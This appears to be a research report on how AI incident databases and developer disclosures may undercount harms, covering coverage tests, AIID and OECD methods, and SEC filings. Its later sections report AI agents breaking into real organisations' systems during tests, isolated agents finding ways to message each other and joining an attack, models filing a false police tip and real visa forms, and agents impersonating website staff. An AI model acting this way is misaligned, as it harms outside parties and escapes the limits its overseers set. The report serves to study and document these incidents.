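An analyst can check whether a change comes from lost contributors by following a fixed panel of reporters that took part in every period. In the earlier example of ten companies, the eight that kept reporting went from 40 incidents to 80, a doubling that was visible in a fixed panel but not in the total. But companies with bad news may be more likely to leave, and then the panel represents only the safer ones. Panel members can also keep reporting but leave more out. CDC recommends tracking how completely reporters fill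 in their forms as well as how many take part. A growing share of blank or "unknown" answers is an easy sign of missing detail to look for.

Archived copies of web pages can reveal changes that nobody announced, such as a new definition, a missing test or a different total for an earlier year. An analyst who saves a copy of a database every month can also see when each entry first appeared and build a reporting triangle, even if the database does not publish entry dates. The archive can date a change only to the period between two saved copies. A missing passage may also have moved to another page, so the analyst should search for it before concluding that it was deleted.

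### Warning signs

Some signs of degradation are easy to monitor without a second source. They cannot prove that reporting has degraded, but they can help an analyst decide when to run a check that takes more resources.

The CDC advises comparing the time a surveillance system should take to release its data with the time it actually takes, and warns that staff shortages can make a system unreliable. If a quarterly AI incident roundup starts to arrive in the fourth or fifth month, its editors may also be missing more incidents. They may equally be checking each incident more carefully, so the analyst should look at the entries as well as the date.

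A rising share of severe events is another sign of degradation. Journalists and editors who are short of time will probably still notice a death, but they may skip a minor error. Suppose 20 severe and 180 minor incidents happen every year. A database that records all the severe incidents and half of the minor ones will have 110 entries, 18 per cent of them severe. If it later records only a quarter of the minor ones, it will have 65 entries, 31 per cent of them severe. AI would appear to have become more dangerous, although only coverage had changed. The same pattern would appear if AI really had started to cause worse harm, or if a new definition excluded minor events, as NHTSA's did in 2025.

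To monitor developers' own disclosures, an analyst can record who revealed each incident first. If outsiders revealed 5 of a company's 20 known incidents one year and 12 of 20 the next, the company may have become less open, or it may have attracted more attention from journalists and security researchers. The analyst can partly separate these explanations by checking whether the company already knew about the incidents that outsiders revealed. If it did not, it failed to detect them rather than withholding them.

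### Recall tests

The most direct way to measure a database's coverage is to take events from an independent source and count how many of them the database contains. If it contains A of them and lacks C, its coverage of those events is A / (A + C). Evaluators of disease surveillance often use medical records or registries as the independent source.

An analyst might use court filings to check how many AI incidents a voluntary database captures. They would remove any cases that do not meet the database's definition of an incident, allow time for normal delays, and search the database for each remaining case by company, product and date. If the database has 40 of 200 cases, it covers 20 per cent of that kind of incident. To test for a decline, the analyst would repeat the search for another year with the same type of source, rules and waiting time.

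If the database has 20% of the cases from the earlier year but only 10% (20 of 200) from the later year, coverage has probably halved. With only 40 cases in each year, a fall from 8 to 4 would also be a halving, but it could easily be due to chance.

A recall test shares some weaknesses with capture–recapture. If the independent source relies on newspapers, as the database does, coverage will look too high. But the source does not have to be complete or stay the same size. If the number of court cases doubles and the database still contains 20 per cent of them, its coverage of court cases has not changed. The mix of cases does have to be similar each year, because a database may be much better at finding lawsuits against famous companies than disputes with small employers.

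*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) contains a collection of incidents that could show what news-based databases miss, because it does not depend on journalists. The researchers searched posts on the social network X for transcripts and screenshots of conversations in which AI systems seemed to be covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not want, or behaving in related ways. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. However, many of these might fall outside a database's definition of an incident because they caused no harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that databases can take months to add a report, so a test soon after March 2026 would have counted late entries as missing.

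Comparing the growth in reported incidents with the growth in discussion of the topic can help check whether rising interest explains the increase. In one study, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. This makes it less likely that more discussion produced the whole increase. But people may also have become more willing to post a transcript when something went wrong, which would not necessarily show up in the number of posts about scheming.

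A recall test finds missing events but not false ones. If a database has 80 genuine incidents one year and 60 genuine incidents plus 20 false alarms the next, its total stays at 80 even though the number of genuine incidents has fallen by a quarter. CDC suggests that anyone measuring coverage may also need to check what share of recorded cases are genuine. If a database uses software to select incidents, an analyst could read a random sample of entries from each year and check them against the written definition of an incident.

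| Method | What it can detect | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay correction | Recent events hidden by late entry, if delays are stable or the model tracks how they change | The date of each event and of its entry |
| Delay comparison with equal waiting times | Slower reporting | The same dates for at least two periods |
| Capture–recapture | Coverage loss in the lists, but not in a source they share | At least two lists, and preferably three, with entries that can be matched |
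| Re-scoring documents | Less informative documentation | Old and new documents, including linked ones, and fixed indicators |
| Overlap period | A change of definition or method | The same events counted under both rules |
| Fixed panel | Loss of contributors | Counts for each reporter in every period |
| Archived copies | Unannounced edits and revised totals | Dated copies of the page or database |
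| Warning signs | Possible delay or coverage loss | Release dates, severity of events and who revealed them first |
| Recall test | Coverage loss at any stage after the independent source found the event | Comparable independent lists of events from at least two dates |
| Sample of entries | False alarms that replace missing events in the total | Random entries from each period and a written definition |

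## Evidence from AI incident databases

The totals in both AIID and AIM are rising, so any false stability would have to be in a single category or in a rate calculated from those totals. How likely this is depends on how each database produces its entries.

### How AIID turns documents into incidents

People submit news articles, court filings and other documents to AIID. Each document is called a report, and the event it describes is called an incident. By about May 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit something they happened to read, though some search for incidents or set up alerts.

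An editor then decides what the document shows. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the tests in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose second version appeared on 1 October 2026. There must be a specific event that harmed, or nearly harmed, someone or something. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. When later newspaper stories, lawsuits or regulators' responses concern the same incident, editors add them to the existing record instead of creating another.

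In December 2022, McGregor and two colleagues introduced a distinction on the AI Incident Database's blog between incidents, issues and variants. An issue is a possible harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually an issue if nobody relies on it. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Under the current guide, editors choose whether to file an event under an existing incident, as a variant or as a new incident, so filing it as a variant appears not to increase the incident count.

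### What happens when a harm becomes routine

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 10 people in one year, and editors create 10 incident records. The next year it harms 200 people in the same way. Editors might create 10 more records and file the other cases as variants, or journalists might cover most of the cases in a single article about the trend. The incident count would be 10 in both years.

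AIID's editors have good reasons for grouping events. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that reports on car crashes often group many accidents together, without enough detail to tell them apart. One AIID incident covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In November 2026, editors added a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims as a single incident.

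If editors were grouping more events into each incident than before, the number of reports per incident might rise. In AIID it seems to have fallen slightly, from 4.4 in 2024 (about 3,300 reports on 750 incidents) to 4.0 in 2026 (5,866 submissions for 1,460 incidents). This is only weak evidence against heavier grouping, because a single report can cover hundreds of harmed people and recent incidents have had less time to attract reports.

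The new guide could instead raise the count. It allows editors to keep one incident for a whole campaign, such as a disinformation operation, alongside separate incidents for its parts. Atherton and McGregor present this as an addition or clarification, so it may only describe what editors already did. If editors previously recorded only the campaign, counts from October 2026 onwards will be higher for the same events and not comparable with earlier counts.

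### AIID's growing intake

AIID's editors number each new incident, so we can use those numbers to count how many incidents the database adds. The count for February to April 2026 is the difference between the incident numbers in the roundups before and after that period. The last row uses the highest incident number on the database's home page in mid-November.

| Period of entry | New incident numbers | Average per month | Source |
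|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | More than 60 | More than 30 | Atherton |
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 | Atherton |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 | Atherton |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 | Calculated |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 | Atherton |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | About 60 | AI Incident Database |

AIID's monthly intake therefore grew by more than three quarters in about a year. The search for older Kosovo cases explains only part of this growth, since the count for May to July would still be above 130 without them. These figures make it unlikely that AIID is running out of contributors or editors, but its coverage could still have fallen if harm grew faster than intake.

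Better searching by editors may also have contributed to the increase. Of the five newest entries on AIID's home page in mid-November, only one displayed a news agency's story. The others displayed notices from a hospital, a city government and a medical chamber, and a research organisation's account of its own experience. Five entries are too few to show a change, but if editors now look beyond the news more often, AIID's coverage has improved.

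The table counts incidents by when editors entered them, whereas Stanford HAI's annual totals, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, count them by when they happened. The 467 incident numbers that AIID added between February and mid-November 2026 include older events, so they are not comparable with the 362. The annual total rose by 55 per cent, but editors are still adding past events. If Stanford HAI took both totals from the same copy of the database, editors had a year longer to add incidents from 2024, and the true growth was probably faster. If it kept the 2024 figure from its previous edition, editors had about the same amount of time to add incidents for each year.

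AIID's intake has fallen at least once. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), three business students at George Washington University, wrote in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* that the database took in fewer reports in 2022. They attributed this to "a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents" but gave no evidence, and their results had not been peer-reviewed. The Responsible AI Collaborative was still recruiting its founding staff in March 2022, so a shortage of editors is plausible. Journalists may also have had fewer stories to write before ChatGPT came out that November. One test of the students' explanation would be whether editors later found many more incidents from 2022 than they usually find for a past year.

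The frequency of the blog's roundups of new incidents is a poor guide to intake, which rose as the roundups became less frequent. The roundups were monthly until July 2024, then covered two months at a time, and have been quarterly since August 2025. There were none for the second half of 2023, though the students found a large increase in reports about ChatGPT that year. Each quarterly roundup has appeared within 11 days of the end of its period.

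AIID's finances are a better reason to worry about its future coverage. McGregor wrote in January 2026 that the project had always worked on a tight budget and that its hosting costs had jumped in December. In November 2025, visitors had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. He doubted that charitable grants suit long-term maintenance, and announced a one-year trial of sponsorship by AI safety and compliance organisations. Sponsors would get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. That could influence which kinds of incident editors look for, even if nobody intended it.

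McGregor did not mention a backlog of unedited submissions. The entries on the home page in mid-November suggest that delays vary. Editors had already added a bus crash in Japan from 9 November, but the Taiwanese scam had been in the news since 2 September. AIID publishes its submission queue, so anyone who saved a copy every month could see whether it was growing.

### Labels that change within AIID

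The count for a category can be misleading even when the total is reliable. The October 2026 guide expands AIID's labels for AI agents and AI coding assistants, among others. Editors who revise an old entry do not have to research which systems were involved, so many older incidents may never get the new labels. A chart of incidents labelled as involving AI agents could then rise sharply from late 2026 partly because editors started using the label. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts for each label reflect current tagging practice and may change when editors clean up old records.

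Some AIID labels cover only part of the database. In 2024, CSET's classification of harms covered 214 of its more than 750 incidents, and a classification of technical causes covered 188, according to Paeth and colleagues. Counting incidents in these categories over time would partly measure how many incidents annotators had labeled. If they stopped labeling, incidents in every category would appear to fall to zero.

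Software can label every entry, but someone has to check that it does so consistently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on AIID reports. This check needs repeating whenever the model changes, because two models with the same overall accuracy may still label different numbers of incidents as discrimination or misinformation.

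### The OECD's switch to language models

AIM's software depends on particular OpenAI models. According to the methodology the OECD had published by September 2025, GPT-4o mini does the first sorting of events and GPT-4o does the second, both from a summary of each event.

The software next classifies each article and gives the event the label most of its articles received. If one article describes an injury and two discuss a possible injury, an event that began as an incident is labeled a hazard. The balance between incidents and hazards can therefore change because journalists write more speculative articles. Finally, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compares each new event with the 10 most similar ones in AIM and determines whether to merge them.

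According to the OECD's archived methodology, Event Registry also categorised the incidents before the switch in November 2024. The OECD was still relabelling those earlier entries in September 2025, and it is unclear whether it has finished. Until it confirms that it has, comparisons of entries from before and after the switch could mix two categorisation methods.

Relabelling may not fully repair the series either. The OECD describes the relabelling as covering incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If it covers only those, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover incidents that the old software wrongly rejected. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year. The old software finds 60 of them and adds 20 false alarms, for a total of 80, while the new software finds 90 with no false alarms. Without relabelling, the count rises from 80 to 90 when the software changes. Relabelling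 removes the 20 false alarms, so the count instead rises from 60 to 90, which makes the false increase larger.

AIM's software rejects nearly every event it analyses, so a small change in its strictness can greatly change the number of entries. It analyses about 1,000 AI events a day. The methodology gives two figures for how many of these become incidents or hazards, about 10 and about 30. AIM's front page supports the higher figure. It listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 19,027 in mid-November, an increase of about 34 a day. If a new model accepted 1 per cent of the roughly 970 events that the old model rejected each day, it would add about 10 entries a day and raise the daily count by about a third.

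OpenAI may retire the models that AIM uses, and the OECD would then have to replace them even if it wanted to keep its method constant. To measure the effect of the switch, the OECD would need to run the old and new models in parallel before the old ones became unavailable.

AIM's four-day limit on grouping articles can also inflate its count. If a family sues a chatbot company a year after a death, for example, the new coverage can produce another entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

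A similar search of AIID found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and 6 of the 12 described individual cases. AIM yielded fewer individual cases for 2025, even though it had about ten times as many entries as AIID in total. This shows that a database's size is a poor measure of its coverage, though it does not prove that AIM missed any cases, because the two searches used different filters.

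### A falling share of AI news

In September and November 2026, AIM's front page carried the same statement that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, although AIM had gained nearly 2,000 entries in between. The statement does not give a date for the start of the fall. The number of incidents can rise while their share falls. For example, if AIM finds 900 incidents among 30,000 AI events in one month and 1,200 among 60,000 in a later month, the share drops from 3 to 2 per cent while the number of incidents rises by a third.

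The OECD's February 2026 working paper on media-reported incidents has a similar limitation, because it sorts themes by whether their share of coverage is growing or shrinking. A theme can lose share because journalists wrote more about something else. If online fraud incidents rose from 50 out of 500 to 80 out of 1,000, their share would fall from 10 to 8 per cent even though their number rose by 60 per cent. The paper is useful for seeing what journalists cover, but a theme with a shrinking share may still be causing more harm.

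### Fewer incidents per use

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This is the clearest case in which a decline in reporting could look like an improvement in safety.

AIID's entries grew more slowly than the incident index as a whole. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting to AIID outweighs the effect of greater public attention to AI. The ratio still fell by 69 per cent when they left AIID out, so the improvement does not depend on AIID, although including it makes the improvement look larger.

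Over two years, AIID's generative AI entries roughly doubled while the index of AI use grew about nineteenfold. If harm per use had stayed the same and under-reporting explained the whole decline in entries per use, the share of harms that reached AIID would have had to fall by about 90 per cent. If harm per use had halved, the share would still have had to fall by about 80 per cent. Drops that large seem unlikely for fatal crashes but easier to imagine for routine errors that neither users nor journalists find worth reporting.

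A comparison that does not depend on journalists shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent. OpenAI may have become better at finding abuse, which would hide a real improvement, and the comparison covers only one year and one company. Still, growing under-reporting in the news would produce this contrast, which is a reason to doubt that AI became five times safer per use.

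Trout and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and note that companies have reasons to hide failures in business settings. They also warn insurers that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe, which a falling average would not reveal. An insurer who saw only the 80 per cent figure, without these warnings, could set premiums too low.

### A trend that depends on one company

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid the problems of raw counts by estimating harm and exposure separately. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then compare two periods and place the result in one of four categories.

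| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

If the evidence is too weak, the trend is labelled unclassifiable, as it was for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Falling coverage can put a harm in the wrong category. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising but fewer harms are reported, an escalating problem can look as if it is being brought under control.

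Their main case study is about how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with Americans who sought support. AIID provided a minimum number of harmful conversations for each year. The 2 matching incidents from 2024 represented 2 conversations, while the 12 from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025.

Nearly all of this increase came from two entries that each covered many conversations. One was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the increase to the two together and do not say how much each contributed. Without these two entries, the minimum for 2025 would be thousands of times smaller.

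Mengesha and colleagues' main estimates depend much more clearly on data from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published results on how well its models responded to such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues used these results to estimate that the share of unsatisfactory responses fell from about 60 per cent in 2024 and early 2025 to 8 per cent by the end of 2025. They then applied both figures to all chatbots, including those of companies that had published nothing comparable.

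The resulting estimates were 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them harmful, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them harmful. The number of harmful conversations had risen, but their share had fallen from 60 to 33 per cent, so Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as mitigating. They tested this classification with a simulation that allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. It gave a 59 per cent chance that the trend was mitigating, 10 per cent that it was escalating and 32 per cent that it was unclassifiable.

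The apparent improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses. They then divided harm by the number of conversations, which cancelled out the 0.15 per cent and left the user numbers to serve only as monthly weights. If the share of bad responses had stayed at 60 per cent, there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million, and the rate of harm per conversation would not have improved.

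OpenAI has no general obligation to update these figures, so an analyst extending the series into 2026 might have to reuse the old ones. If the analyst assumed 0.15 per cent of users and 8 per cent bad responses every month, the estimated rate of harm would stay flat regardless of what was happening in the conversations.

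## Evidence from developers' incident disclosures

A developer's published account of its own failure can include details that news reports rarely contain, such as the day the company first noticed the problem. In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had interfered with other organisations' computer systems. The dates that are public show how long some of these incidents stayed hidden and at which step the delay occurred.

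### The main cases of 2026

A dash means that the date or the source is not established.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | September | Anthropic |
| Agents, some of them linked to OpenAI, misused a web security service | From 6 March or earlier | – | 23 September | Transluce, a research lab |
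| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A test at Google | May | – | September | A press report, which Google then confirmed |
| An Anthropic model submitted visa forms to the US government | May 2026 and August (2025 in one account) | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Agents tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | – | 30 September | Transluce |
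| An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | The government learned of it on 10 September | – |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

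OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. Within a day it had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the incidents might have stayed unknown without the search.

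In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its Claude model check 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. The July disclosure had therefore left out one of the four incidents now known, although there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding it.

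In October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model used the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer dates the forms to May and August without giving a year, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. If that is right, the first forms went unnoticed for more than a year. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved because some had asked it not to, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip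 To Police*. Readers learned their names from a State Department spokesman and a police press release.

Outsiders found some incidents that no developer had announced. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined traces that agents had left on a public web security service. They found activity dating back to at least 6 March, two months before any similar incident already reported, and linked some of it to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. A week later, the Transluce team and its partners published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), which also describes failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. They found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

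It was unclear whose agents had targeted the Canadian archive. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that the behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. Without knowing who ran the agents, nobody can tell whether a developer noticed the incident and kept quiet about it or failed to notice it.

Seven of the nine incidents in the table had begun by the end of June, but none was public by then, so a chart of public cases made on 30 June would have shown zero incidents.

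### Most of the known delay came before discovery

In every case where the date of discovery is known, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to disclose it afterward. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents, and then one day to disclose this. Anthropic took roughly three months to find the earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July, and then six days to publish its findings. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

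The false police tip is the incident that can be traced in the most detail. A model was generating and carrying out example tasks on web pages when it came across a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting near a crime scene. According to PJ Media, police said that Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told them nine days after that. The public found out after another two days. The site's spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator saw it, but police still criticised the delay.

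Judging by these cases, better monitoring would shorten the delay more than faster publication would. But the table is a biased sample because it omits any incident that a developer found and decided not to disclose, and such incidents would have long gaps between discovery and disclosure. Most of the discovery dates also come from the developers. METR did not examine how OpenAI conducted its investigation, so METR's report is not an independent check on when OpenAI knew. METR's agreement with Anthropic may allow a better check, because Anthropic's employees are free to share confidential information with METR.

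Fast disclosures can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly acted on a false belief that the targets were simulated. After studying the transcripts further, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims in July, and attributed them to its wish to publish quickly. If a database editor recorded the July explanation and never updated the entry, the entry would now give a cause that Anthropic has withdrawn.

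Important parts of a public incident can also remain undisclosed. OpenAI set the dates for METR to investigate, and left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It did let METR return twice, extending the work from two days to six, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. OpenAI called its own investigation extensive and said that outside advisers had helped validate its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

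### A median of 70 days

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main results as of 30 October 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

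The true median delay is probably longer. Because of right truncation, an incident from September 2026 could be in the ledger only if someone disclosed it within about two months. More importantly, incidents that companies never disclose have no delay to measure. Suppose 41 such incidents exist, making 100 in total. The median for all 100 would then be roughly the 50th shortest of the 59 known delays, so only the nine slowest disclosures would have taken longer. If more than 59 incidents never become public, most incidents have no disclosure date, so the median does not exist.

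Searches of old records, like the one Anthropic was doing in the summer of 2026, have the opposite effect, because each old incident they find adds a long delay to the ledger. The median delay could fall once developers finish checking their backlogs, even if they take just as long to notice and disclose new incidents.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents are missing from the public record. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report of 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". This suggests the record is very incomplete, but most of these episodes may turn out to be trivial. Anthropic's own search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found only the same four serious incidents.

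The disclosures also lacked detail. Manifold judged that companies had fully explained the root cause in 24 per cent of incidents and had given the exact model and version in only 12 per cent. Without the version, readers cannot tell whether a newer model has the same fault, and analysts have less information for matching entries across two lists of incidents. Manifold chose which details to look for, and it may benefit commercially if readers find the situation alarming. Its median is still useful as a rough figure, but it covers one period and has no earlier figure for comparison.

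### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and may be liable if they mislead investors. But each company judges which risks a reasonable investor would consider important. Researchers have checked whether companies behind AI incidents disclose those incidents in these filings.

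Chincholikar and Chawla took 307 incidents at 21 listed companies and searched the companies' later filings for disclosure of each one. They found four of the incidents disclosed, or 1.3 per cent.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, a preprint from November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues asked whether companies' filings warned of the same types of risk as the incidents involving them. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the public databases AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event.

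In this study, an incident is "covered" if a company involved disclosed that type of risk both before the incident and in its next filing.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The risk type before and after the incident ("covered") | 845 | 44.5% |
| The risk type only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| The risk type only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| The risk type at neither time ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

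In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The incident counts as covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both times. The filings did not have to mention the student for the incident to count. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. This incident counts as missed because Alphabet disclosed no matching type of risk in its filings.

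The 44.5 per cent and the 1.3 per cent therefore measure different things, since a general warning counts in the larger study but not in the smaller one. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 per cent. In 23 other cases, a company revised its warning to refer to the product, technology or harm involved. With only four disclosures in the smaller study, chance could easily explain the difference between 1.3 and 1.7 per cent. Both studies suggest that a reader relying on these filings would learn of hardly any specific incidents.

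The risk type appeared in a filing after the event for 50 per cent of incidents. That figure is generous, because almost half of the matches the researchers checked and judged valid rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Even if the researchers had counted any AI harm in a filing as a match for any incident, 26 per cent of incidents would still have had no match.

Filings included the risk type in 67 per cent of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2 per cent of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is most likely because such harms seldom cost the company anything, though they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. If AI harm shifted from faulty products towards disinformation, these filings would show very little of the change.

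The study leaves out unlisted companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It also starts from incidents that a public database had already recorded, so an incident that only the developer knows about is missing from both sides of the comparison.

### Whether disclosure is getting slower or rarer

The filings study suggests that disclosure improved over time. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Missed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, while disclosed ones rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. For harms to society, the share missed barely changed, from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

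Much of the improvement could come from standard warnings. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 to 72 per cent. Cybersecurity provides a precedent. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began warning of cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became worse at predicting which companies would suffer a breach. A company that adds a paragraph on AI to every filing will have more of its incidents covered by a warning without disclosing any of them. The 1.7 per cent figure would be a better measure of openness, but it combines incidents from the whole period, so it cannot show a trend.

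Developers and testing companies also published more detailed accounts in 2026. In October the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task to see whether they would misbehave. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, for answers, and some impersonated its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* dates the first episode to 20 October and reports that Trajectory told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such episodes, in which the agents reached no private data.

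Both organisations published their accounts on the same day, within five weeks of the first episode. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, points out that no regulator had required either to do so. Trajectory described its own failings at length, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

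Other companies also disclosed incidents voluntarily. Irregular, which had worked with Anthropic on the tests that went wrong, published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

In the autumn the AI search company Perplexity described an outside attacker whose agent had spent two weeks trying to enter its systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) recounts how Perplexity traced the attacker's server and found evidence that the agent had broken into two other companies. Perplexity's defences had held, and it published the story under its own name. It notified the two breached companies but did not identify them publicly. If companies tend to publish the attacks they repel,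 the public record will make their defences look better than they are.

More post-mortems do not necessarily mean that developers disclose a larger share of incidents, because incidents may have increased faster. Some disclosures also led to others, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic, so part of the increase may come from one short period of searching for incidents and may not last.

Government pressure makes developers' incident counts harder to compare after October 2026. When Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the police tip, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit, declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately. It called this "not optional" but specified no penalties. Federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that defines incidents broadly. An agent's serious breach of its operator's controls counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If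 developers adopt that definition, their counts will include events that the OECD's definition excludes because they caused no harm. An increase in late 2026 could therefore come from pressure to report, a broader definition, or more incidents.

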